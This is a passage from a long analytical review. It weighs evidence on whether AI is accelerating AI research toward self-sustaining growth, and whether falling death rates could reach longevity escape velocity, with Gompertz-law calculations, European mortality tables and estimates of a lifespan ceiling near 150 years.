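
Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop directly. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The answer depends on three quantities multiplied together:

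- how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises
- how far the capability index rises when algorithms become more efficient
- how much research effort rises when the index goes up by a point

For the first, they assume that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled, which gives a value of 1. For the second, the index gains about 6.5 points each time efficiency rises 2.7-fold. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index makes AI research more productive by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents.

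At 9 per cent, the product is about 0.6. If an outside push raises research effort by 10 per cent, the loop eventually adds another 6 per cent, then 3.6 per cent, and so on. The total increase levels off at about 25 per cent, so AI more than doubles the effect of the push but doesn't produce runaway growth.

But the conclusion can easily flip. Another estimate they cite is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent and the loop would already be self-sustaining. On the other hand, research effort has probably grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is a good way to organise the evidence, but the inputs are too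 uncertain to show whether AI has passed the threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic to estimate how much AI now raises researchers' productivity. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If finding them depends as much on experiments as on labour, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her guess for the present to about ten times, or what she describes as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

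Some Anthropic staff gave figures as high as 12 in informal polls, but METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. METR (2026) had earlier made a more cautious calculation from the eightfold rise in code written at Anthropic. It implied that AI had more than doubled researchers' output, unless much of the extra code was wordy or barely useful. Cotra's figure is higher partly because she starts from the speed-up METR measured and assumes that AI caused most of it.

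The measured acceleration was also larger than many specialists had predicted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. It adds that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore relies heavily on unreleased Anthropic models.

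### How large a software explosion would be

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) estimated what would happen after AI took over AI research completely, considering gains from software alone, with no additional chips. Their answer depends on how much automation speeds up research at the start, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how far software is from its limits.

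They estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years of progress would.

"Three years" means three years of combined software and hardware progress at the recent pace. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the computation used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold, their combined effect grows 12- to 15-fold a year, or roughly 1,700- to 3,400-fold over three years. Software alone would take about seven years to produce the same gain at its usual rate of progress.

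These probabilities apply only once AI can do all of the research, and METR found that AI cannot yet do the most important parts alone. The doubled pace at Anthropic therefore does not test the forecast, but it shows that progress can speed up considerably before full automation.

### Whether experiments would hold research back

AI can supply more researchers, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments. If extra labour cannot replace these experiments, millions of AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results.

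Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and experimental computing matter equally at the start and only labour increases. The pace of research then rises as follows:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
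| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double the speed of research, but there is no such limit when σ is 1 or more.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline model, σ is around 2.6, which means labour easily replaces computing, but in the other model σ is close to zero, which means labour can hardly replace computing at all.

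The models differ in what counts as an experiment. The baseline counts all research computing equally, while the other assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the most advanced AI models. Those AI models have grown so much that companies can't run many more experiments of that size than before, even with far more chips. The disagreement is therefore partly about engineering, specifically whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models.

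Some evidence suggests that small experiments often can't replace large ones. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that pretraining algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Improvements that appear mainly in large models are hard to find with small tests. Better researchers could still get more from each experiment by choosing it more carefully or stopping failures early. Whitfill and Wu's data don't show how much that would help, because almost all the researchers in them were human.

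The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against a tight bottleneck only if it was not caused by faster growth in computing for experiments. With σ at 0.5 and equal starting weights, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of software research if computing stayed fixed, and Cotra thinks the pace has more than doubled. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but that does not cover computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. He starts from a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. To double progress in this model, labour must become 3.5 times as productive if computing stays the same, but only twice as productive if computing doubles too.

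On this account, AI's direct contribution falls from METR's 80 per cent to less than half. Tadepalli infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives, so his argument offers a possible explanation for the acceleration but doesn't establish it. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still caused the extra progress indirectly. This feedback can continue only as long as the company can find more money, chips and electricity.

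Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the most useful finding on the dispute, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### Signs in the wider economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of one in national statistics. In his model, the outcome depends on whether businesses across the economy can replace workers with ever-cheaper computing. If they can, growth accelerates and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. If they can't, computing becomes very cheap, but people spend most of their money on goods and services that improve more slowly, which holds growth down.

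Nordhaus tested for signs of a singularity, such as faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital and a larger share of computing in the capital stock. Most tests came out negative. The shares of capital and computing were rising, but so slowly that he did not expect a singularity before about 2100.

In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

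These are good reasons to doubt that an economic singularity is already under way, but they are much weaker evidence against an acceleration in AI research, which employs few people and could speed up enormously before the effect appeared in national statistics. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate without much change in the economy. Nordhaus's tests are therefore better suited to detecting Binder's fully automated economy than an intelligence explosion inside one company.

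### Harder ideas and hard limits

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued more generally that sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders had not provided enough evidence for it. His reasons for doubt were that ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. He added that decades of exponential growth in computing power had brought only roughly linear gains in performance on tasks such as chess.

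The results of 2026 weaken Thorstad's complaint about evidence. He wrote when the feedback loop was mostly hypothetical, and researchers have since measured an acceleration that AI probably helped to cause. He is right about linear gains, and the Epoch index also rises by a roughly constant number of points each time training compute grows by a given factor. But under Cunningham's condition, progress can still accelerate indefinitely if each point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

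Recent mathematics provides mixed evidence on whether ideas are getting harder to find. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the minimum number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices is about n^2.25. As Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, decades of human work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. AI made further progress in a field where human progress had almost stopped. But the proof also supports Thorstad's point about limits, because it rules out any further reduction in the exponent, however intelligent the researcher.

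Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI, since a computer can check a proof. Much of AI research, such as choosing which direction to pursue, has no such check. METR tested this kind of judgement in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement is currently the most plausible of Thorstad's bottlenecks, although nobody has shown that this bottleneck will last.

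### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the speed of invention is a poor guide to AI's impact, because new methods have to become useful products and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign both the buildings and the work. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

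AI's ability to do paid work has improved much faster than this. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

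This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since clients may not hire agents even for projects the agents can do. The executives' survey doesn't confirm their view either, because for most of the three years it covered, agents could do almost none of this work and firms had little to adopt. The better test will be how quickly businesses change now that agents can do a large minority of it. Agents still fail on most of the projects, and Kapoor told reporters in November that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

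The argument is weakest for AI research, because AI companies can start using a new model internally before anyone outside has seen it. Slow adoption would delay new medicines, robots and factories, but it would do little to slow a feedback loop inside the company that builds the models.

### A speed-up, a long acceleration or a singularity

In the most modest outcome, AI speeds up research once, and progress then settles at the new rate or slows down again. This could happen if AI improves only some parts of the work. For example, if two processes each use half of the computing in a training run, eliminating the computing needed for one of them only doubles overall efficiency. Similarly, software that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double that share. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and think them likely.

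In a long super-exponential phase, the growth rate would keep rising for years because AI would take over the remaining tasks before they became bottlenecks. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) did not find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Ord's theorem shows that a full singularity would also require the generation time to fall towards zero. None of the 2026 data measure generation time, and any minimum time for training and testing a new model would rule out a full singularity. This outcome therefore has by far the least support of the three.

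The data so far are not enough to distinguish a one-off speed-up from the start of a long acceleration. If Anthropic keeps working at twice its old pace, in three years it will make as much progress as it would have made in six at the old pace. If the pace doubles again in each of the next two years, to four and then eight times the old pace, it will make fourteen years' worth in the same period. The two paths are identical for the first year, which is about as long as METR has been able to measure.

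## How fast death rates would have to fall to outpace ageing

To reach longevity escape velocity, death rates at every adult age would have to fall by about 9 per cent a year and keep falling at that pace. In Western Europe they fell by roughly 1 to 2 per cent a year in the 2010s. Governments record deaths by age every year, so this threshold is much easier to check than the one for self-sustaining AI progress, which depends on quantities nobody has measured well.

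### Period and remaining life expectancy

The life expectancy reported in the news is normally period life expectancy, the average lifespan people would have if today's death rates at every age never changed. Statisticians calculate it from the share of people of each age who died in a given year. Real people instead face the death rates of each year they live through. A baby born in 2026, for example, would face the death rates of 2116 at age 90.

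Escape velocity concerns remaining life expectancy, the average number of further years lived by people who have reached a given age. De Grey points out two reasons why subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth underestimates this number. First, deaths before age 60 lower life expectancy at birth, but a 60-year-old has already survived those years. Second, death rates at later ages will probably fall before the person reaches them.

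The first reason is arithmetic and applies even if medicine does not improve. The second depends on future medical progress, which period tables leave out. They would therefore still show a remaining life expectancy of a few decades for people who had reached escape velocity, however long those people actually lived.

### Deriving the threshold

From about the age of 30, the risk of dying rises by roughly the same percentage with every year of age. Demographers call this the Gompertz law. De Grey put the rise at about 10 per cent a year. *Longitudinal analysis of blood markers reveals progressive loss of resilience* (Pyrkov, Avchaciov and colleagues, 2021) gives a doubling every eight years, which is about 9 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, an 80-year-old's risk is 6.7 times a 60-year-old's.

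As a formula, the death rate at age x is Ae^(bx), where A sets the general level and b the steepness. A rise of 10 per cent a year makes b about 0.095. Now suppose that medicine lowers death rates at every age by the same percentage each year. After t years, the death rate at age x is

m(x, t) = Ae^(bx − ct)

where c measures the speed of medical progress. Someone aged x₀ at the start is x₀ + t years old by then, so that person's own death rate is

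Ae^(b(x₀ + t) − ct) = Ae^(bx₀) × e^((b − c)t)

The first factor is the person's risk at the start, and the second is how that risk changes over time. If c is smaller than b, the risk keeps rising, but more slowly than it would without progress. If c equals b, progress cancels ageing and the risk stays constant. If c is larger than b, the risk falls every year.

To cancel a 10 per cent annual rise, death rates must fall by 1 − 1/1.10, or 9.1 per cent, a year. De Grey's threshold of about 10 per cent is this figure rounded up. With Pyrkov's slightly slower rise, the required fall is 8.3 per cent.

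If death rates fell by 9.1 per cent a year, they would halve about every seven years. After 20 years, an 80-year-old would have the same risk of dying as a 60-year-old has today, and after 50 years a 110-year-old would too.

A 60-year-old whose chance of dying stayed at 1 per cent a year would live another 100 years on average, because the average wait for an event is one divided by its yearly chance. A period life table that starts at the same risk and raises it by 10 per cent with each year of age gives only 21 more years. The table below gives the average remaining years for other speeds of progress, assuming that each continues for ever.

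| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | Average years left for the 60-year-old |
|---|---|
| none | 21 |
| 2 per cent | 24 |
| 5 per cent | 32 |
| 8 per cent | 56 |
| 9.1 per cent | 100 |
| 10 per cent | infinite |

Most of the benefit comes just below the threshold. If death rates fell by 5 per cent a year, that would be more than halfway there but would add only 11 years, so modest gains in lifespan are a poor guide to how close a society is to escape velocity. In the last row, the risk shrinks by about 1 per cent a year, and 37 per cent of such people would never die. This is an artefact of the formula, which lets even the risk of fatal accidents fall towards zero.

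Slower ageing would instead help by reducing b, the rate at which risk rises with age. If a drug halved b for the 60-year-old, their average remaining life would rise from 21 years to 31 with no further progress. Death rates would then have to fall by only 4.7 per cent a year to hold their risk steady.

The formula treats progress as smooth, but treatments arrive one at a time. If a new treatment came every 20 years and undid 20 years of ageing, cutting the risk of death by 85 per cent, progress would meet the threshold on average. But only about 55 per cent of 60-year-olds with a 1 per cent annual risk of death would survive the 20-year wait for the first treatment, compared with 91 per cent of 40-year-olds.

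### Why a steady middle-aged risk is not enough

In 2005, Rafal Smigrodzki, a researcher who had helped develop a possible way to replace age-damaged mitochondria, raised an objection on a gerontology mailing list. Fight Aging!'s *Rafal Smigrodzki on Actuarial Escape Velocity* reproduces the exchange. He pointed out that medicine advancing at exactly the threshold speed would freeze people's risk of death at its current level. That would be excellent for babies, but fifty-year-olds would still have a fifty-year-old's risk at 70 and at 100, and all of them would eventually die. He thought the first people to live indefinitely had probably already been born, but that most of them were babies.

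At a constant 1 per cent risk of death a year, half of a group of 60-year-olds would die within 69 years and about one in 12,000 would reach the age of 1,000, which supports his claim.

De Grey replied that the analysis was right but that his theory predicted more than a constant risk of death. Under his theory, people who only just lived long enough to get the first treatments would regain the health and death risk of young adults within a few decades. Death rates would have to fall faster than the threshold, at least for a time, for this to happen.

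In his original article, he claimed that if death rates at all ages fell by 10 per cent a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. With the same annual fall, the formula above implies that the share of people who escape altogether is 68 per cent for those aged 50 at the start, 37 per cent at 60, 8 per cent at 70 and about 0.1 per cent at 80. These shares are sensitive to how far progress exceeds the threshold, but in every version a decade or two of age makes a large difference.

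De Grey also reported that, in a computer analysis he did with Chris Phoenix, the rate at which new treatments must keep arriving soon becomes "absurdly slow". This is plausible if the treatments restore youth, because people with a young adult's risk of death have time to wait for the next one. A 30-year-old's risk could rise nearly sevenfold over 20 years and still be below 0.3 per cent a year. The argument fails if some kind of damage that matters only late in life proves much harder to repair than the rest.

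### How long people would live without ageing

Even with perfect treatments for ageing, people would still die from accidents, infections and other causes that also kill the young. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long people would then live by taking death rates from life tables and holding them constant. If the yearly risk of death is λ, the share of people still alive after t years is e^(−λt), and half have died after ln(2)/λ years.

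If people kept the death rate of Swiss 30-year-olds throughout their lives, their median lifespan would be 1,759 years. Their yearly risk of death would be about 1 in 2,540, so their average lifespan would be about 2,540 years. One person in 100,000 would live more than 29,000 years. The rate covers all causes of death at that age, including disease and drug abuse, so people who could die only in accidents would live somewhat longer.

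The median depends heavily on which age's risk is used. It rises to 10,395 years with the risk of Swiss eight-year-olds, who have the lowest death rate of any age, but is only one more year with the risk of 110-year-olds. Switzerland is also a favourable case, because Efimov and colleagues chose it for its low death rate at age 30.

Living 1,000 years would not require any improvement in safety, because someone whose annual risk of death stayed at that of a Swiss 30-year-old would have about a two in three chance of living another 1,000 years. An average lifespan of 5,000 years, the figure Smigrodzki used in his objection, would also require the death rate from accidents and all other remaining causes to fall by half.

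### How fast death rates have fallen

Most longevity statistics give life expectancy instead of death rates, but the Gompertz formula converts one into the other. Since bx − ct equals b(x − ct/b), falling death rates have the same effect as making everyone c/b years younger each year. Life expectancy therefore rises by about c/b years per year. At the threshold, where c equals b, it rises by one year per year, which is how Steele (2026) defines escape velocity in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*. The two definitions agree as long as death rates fall by the same percentage at every age.

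In a well-known 2002 study, the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that women's life expectancy in whichever country led the world had risen by three months a year for 160 years, a quarter of the rate needed for escape velocity. Under the Gompertz law, death rates would have to fall by about 2.4 per cent a year to raise life expectancy by three months a year. Vaupel expected the trend to continue but did not think it led to escape velocity. *In Methuselah's Mould* gives his view that life expectancy could reach 100 in six decades, "but not 500".

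More recent gains have been smaller. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, 2026) studied 450 regions in 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019, the last year before the pandemic. They ranked the regions each year by life expectancy and compared how quickly life expectancy rose. The table gives the gains in days per year, where escape velocity would be 365.

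| Regions | Men, 1990s | Men, 2010s | Women, 1990s | Women, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the highest life expectancy | 64 | 96 | 56 | 48 |
| Top tenth | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| Average of all regions | 101 | 65 | 72 | 40 |
| Bottom tenth | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

Bonnet and colleagues describe progress in the leading regions as remarkably stable and conclude that life expectancy has not reached its limits. That is fair for the single best region, but in the top tenth as a whole, gains fell by 14 per cent for men and 27 per cent for women between the 1990s and the 2010s, a milder slowdown than elsewhere.

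They also calculated how fast the chance of dying within certain age ranges was falling, in per cent per year:

| Ages | Men, 1990s | Men, 2010s | Women, 1990s | Women, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–54 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 55–74 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 75–84 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The highest of these figures would have to be almost four times as high to reach 9.1, and the lowest thirteen times as high. The figures also fit the Gompertz formula well. For women, the chance of dying fell by 1.5 to 1.7 per cent a year over the whole period. By the formula, that should add 58 to 66 days a year to life expectancy, and the actual gain was 60 days a year.

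### Whether the slowdown marks a limit

S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, thinks gains in life expectancy are shrinking because medicine can do little more to extend life without treating ageing itself. In 1990 he predicted that life expectancy would level off at around 85. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues, uses data from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest. Gains slowed almost everywhere except in South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made much of their progress recently, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

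According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an average of 5.1 per cent of women and 1.8 per cent of men born in these places would reach 100 at current death rates. The chances are highest in Hong Kong, at 12.8 per cent for women and 4.4 per cent for men. In the United States, they are 3.1 and 1.3 per cent.

In the title of their 2024 paper, Olshansky and colleagues use "radical life extension" to mean a gain of about 0.3 years of life expectancy per year, whereas the phrase usually means living far beyond 120. The outcome they call implausible is therefore a return to roughly the pace of the twentieth century, which is less than a third of escape velocity. They calculate that if that pace had continued, about one Japanese woman in five would live past 120 and 6 per cent would reach 150.

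Curing diseases one by one would add little to life expectancy. Olshansky estimates in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that a cure for cancer would add about three years and a cure for heart disease about four and a half. Curing every fatal disease would bring life expectancy to about 90. The gains are small because the risk of death doubles with about every seven years of age, a pattern known as the Gompertz law. If medicine permanently halved the death rate at every age, life expectancy would therefore rise by only about seven years. Reaching escape velocity would require halving death rates again about every seven years.

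Further gains may be harder still. According to the 2024 paper, men's death rates must fall by 9.5 per cent to raise their life expectancy from 82 to 83, almost exactly what the Gompertz formula gives for each extra year. Women's death rates must fall by 20.3 per cent to raise their life expectancy from 88 to 89. If that is right, each extra year of life expectancy near 90 requires about twice the fall in death rates that the formula implies. The threshold for a person's own risk stays the same, though, because it depends only on how steeply death rates rise with age.

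The European data don't fit well with a biological limit. Such a limit should slow progress first among the oldest people, but death rates at 75 to 84 fell about as fast in the 2010s as in the 1990s. Almost all of the slowdown was at 55 to 74. In western Germany, more women in this age group were dying by the end of the period, and Bonnet and colleagues think the likely cause is that smoking became common among women there later than in other countries. In the 1960s, too, many experts thought death rates had little further to fall, just before better prevention and treatment of heart disease brought them down further.

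The dispute over what caused the slowdown hardly affects the comparison with escape velocity. Even in the 1990s, before the slowdown, European men gained only 101 days of life expectancy a year and women 72.

### Kurzweil's five months a year

Kurzweil claims that people are already much closer. As Business Today (2026) reports, he estimates that scientific progress now adds about five months to life expectancy for every year a person lives. He expects this to reach a full year by 2032.

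Under the Gompertz law, a gain of five months a year would require death rates to fall by about 4 per cent a year at every age. None of the groups of regions that Bonnet and colleagues compared gained that much, about 152 days a year, in any decade after 1992. The highest figure is 129 days a year, for men in the bottom tenth of regions in the 1990s, when eastern Germany was catching up after reunification. Steele puts the current gain at a couple of months a year.

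Kurzweil might answer that averages are the wrong test. When his 2024 book came out, he gave a figure of "as much as four months" in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* and applied it only to people who are diligent about healthcare and nutrition. Such people live longer than average, and so do the rich. In 2014, life expectancy for the top 1 per cent of American earners was 89 for women, about 10 years more than for women in the bottom 1 per cent, and 87 for men, about 15 years more than for men in the bottom 1 per cent.

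But those are differences in how long people live, and Kurzweil's claim is about how fast life expectancy is rising. Someone who takes up good habits gets most of the benefit once. To gain five months every year, diligent people would have to keep moving further ahead of everyone else, and he offers no data showing that they do. The nearest available comparison is the longest-lived region, where men's life expectancy rose by about three months a year in the 2010s and women's by less than two.

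He may also be counting discoveries that have not yet reached patients. If so, the five months is a forecast of their effects and cannot be tested against current death rates. His figures have also not risen steadily, since in 2001 he put the yearly gain in average lifespan at almost half a year, more than he claims now.

### Trends without a treatment for ageing

Believers in escape velocity mostly accept the figures on past gains but object to using them as a forecast, because nobody in the populations studied was taking a treatment that slowed or reversed ageing.

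In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, agrees that medicine and public health did not slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, but adds that nobody used any strategy meant to do so. Doctors instead helped more people reach old age. Data from that period can show how far this approach goes, but not whether a different one could go further. De Grey accepted that people would gain no more than another decade without a breakthrough against ageing, but complained that the 2024 paper gave no reason for calling such a breakthrough implausible.

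Olshansky concedes much of this. He writes that ageing is "inherently modifiable" and that evolution could not have produced a fixed limit. He supports research on drugs to slow ageing, mainly to keep people healthy for longer. In 2000 he made a bet with the biologist Steven Austad, who thought the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Austad said the 2024 paper changed nothing, since both had agreed from the start that nobody would reach 150 without a breakthrough, probably one made by the middle of the century.

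Demographic trends can't settle this disagreement, because it is about biology. Mair's argument is a good reply to the claim that the slowdown proves much longer lives are impossible. It also counts against Kurzweil's version of escape velocity, in which the gains have already begun and only need to accelerate. If no treatment for ageing has yet affected death rates, the existing gains are not an early stage of the process supposed to lead to escape velocity. Evidence for that process has to come from experiments on animals and people.

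### Estimates of a ceiling near 150 years

Several research groups have estimated the maximum human lifespan, and many of their estimates are close to 150 years. Jeanne Calment, a French woman who lived to 122, has the longest confirmed lifespan.

Pyrkov and colleagues studied how quickly the body recovers from disturbances. They combined routine blood counts into a score that predicts the risk of death, then used repeated tests on the same people to measure how long the score took to return to normal after a fluctuation. Recovery took about two weeks for people around 40 and more than eight weeks for people around 90. The speed of recovery fell roughly linearly with age. If that trend continued, it would reach zero at some age between 120 and 150, and the body could no longer recover from any disturbance. Step counts from wearable devices gave a similar result.

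The oldest people in the blood data were 90, so this estimate extrapolates at least 30 years beyond the data. Small changes in the slope of the fitted line change the estimate a lot, and the fit for recovery speed alone gives a range of about 110 to 170 years. Pyrkov and colleagues call the result an absolute limit on human lifespan, but they mean for people whose ageing is untreated. They argue that curing individual diseases would not raise the limit much but treating ageing might, and they know of no law of nature that forbids this.

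Other methods are also limited to data from people who aged without treatment. Gonçalves and Weon (2023), in *Limits to lifespan growth*, cite estimates of around 125 years and argue from the mathematical shape of survival curves that a limit is inevitable. *Epigenetic estimates reveal a species-specific extension of lifespan in modern humans* uses statistical models called ageing clocks, which here estimate biological age from DNA methylation (chemical tags on DNA that change with age). Most of the clocks give a potential lifespan between 128 and 202 years, though they become less accurate at advanced ages.

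Efimov and colleagues asked a question more relevant to escape velocity: how long would people live if medicine cured every part of ageing except mutations in the body's cells? They chose mutations because these destroy information that seems especially hard to restore. A neuron picks up about 24 mutations a year, and they estimate that each has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing it. Mutations therefore kill about 0.24 per cent of neurons a year, which the body does not replace. In their model, a typical brain fails after about 198 years, when it has lost nearly 40 per cent of its neurons. The heart, whose muscle cells are also irreplaceable, fails after about 212 years.

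Healthy liver cells can divide to replace dead ones. In the model, the liver lasts more than 37,000 years, and with help from stem cells it does not fail within the simulation's 100,000 years.

Efimov and colleagues get a median lifespan of 156 years when they add the ordinary risks a 30-year-old faces and treat organ failures as independent. Under other assumptions about how failures in different organs are related, the median ranges from 146 to 194 years. The longest-lived person in 100,000 would reach 470.

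This ceiling explicitly assumes that the damage goes unrepaired, with no transplants, no replacement of neurons and no treatment that reduces mutations. Even under that assumption the ceiling is uncertain, because nobody knows precisely how often a mutation kills a cell, and the plausible range changes the predicted lifespans by a factor of ten to a hundred. Efimov and colleagues used a value near the top of that range, which makes their predicted lifespans relatively short.

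In BBC Science Focus' *We’ve found the true limit on how long humans can live*, the ageing researcher João Pedro de Magalhães said that any limit based only on mutations is highly speculative, because mutations are just one candidate cause of ageing. His own work raises the possibility that ageing comes from the way cells are programmed. He suggested that reprogramming them might let people live for 20,000 years. Accidents and infections would also have to become much rarer, because people who kept the death risk of a Swiss eight-year-old throughout their lives would still live only about 15,000 years on average.

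The model is more useful as a guide to what treatments would have to achieve. A programme that repaired everything except neurons and heart muscle would roughly double today's lifespan but extend it no further. But someone who is 50 when such treatments arrive would probably live about another century, which would give researchers that long to learn how to replace those cells.

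## Which treatments for ageing have been tested and what they did

Several treatments lengthen the lives of middle-aged mice. Many drugs lengthen human life by treating a particular disease, but no trial has shown that any drug does so by slowing or reversing ageing. Some researchers try to slow the processes that damage the body, while others try to repair existing damage. Longevity escape velocity depends more on repair, because the first people who would need to benefit are already old.

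### Slowing damage or repairing it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a body picks up one unit of damage a year and fails at 85 units, so a 60-year-old has 25 years left. A drug that slowed further damage by a fifth would raise this to about 31 years. A treatment that removed half of the existing damage would raise it to 55 years, and doctors could repeat it later.

Work on slowing ageing began with the observation that animals of nearly every species live longer if they eat less throughout life. In 2004, several prominent gerontologists hoped to imitate this effect with drugs and often predicted that people would live 20 per cent longer. One of them, the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, thought medicine could extend life only modestly, by perhaps 30 per cent.

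De Grey thought even these predictions were too high for drugs that imitate hunger. He argued on evolutionary grounds that hunger adds little more time to the lives of long-lived species than to those of short-lived ones. If so, a drug that gives a mouse a few extra months would give a person little more than that, rather than a fifth of a lifetime.

De Grey is now president of the LEV Foundation, a non-profit named after longevity escape velocity. The foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* also argues for repair on the grounds that metabolism is so interconnected and so poorly understood that changing one part nearly always disturbs others. The foundation argues that doctors could remove damage without understanding everything that caused it, just as mechanics can keep an old car running by replacing worn parts without redesigning the engine.

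### De Grey's seven kinds of damage

De Grey's list has seven entries, each with a proposed repair. One involves mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, which carry a few genes of their own. Another involves telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Telomeres shorten as cells divide, and cancer cells usually need to rebuild them to keep dividing.

| Damage | Proposed repair | Support de Grey cited in 2004 |
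|---|---|---|
| Lost cells that the body does not replace | Stem cells and growth factors | A review of stem cell research |
| Harmful cells that do not die, including senescent cells | Destroy or remove them | Removing abdominal fat reversed insulin resistance in the liver |
| Mutations that cause cancer | Delete the genes that rebuild telomeres | His own proposal |
| Mutations in mitochondria | Put working copies of the genes in the cell nucleus | One relocated gene restored energy production |
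| Waste inside cells | Add microbial enzymes that can digest it | His own proposal |
| Waste between cells, such as the plaques of Alzheimer's disease | Vaccines that make the immune system clear it | A vaccine reduced Alzheimer-like damage in mice |
| Chemical links that stiffen tissue | Drugs that break the links | A drug made arteries more elastic |

Most of this evidence concerned one kind of damage in one tissue. None of it showed that repairing all seven kinds would make an animal live much longer, which was de Grey's main claim.

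The plan could also fail if it leaves out a kind of damage. The LEV Foundation itself says that repairing only some kinds brings only marginal gains, because the others still kill people just as soon. If the list lacks an eighth kind that is fatal at 95, people would still die at about that age even if the other seven were repaired perfectly.

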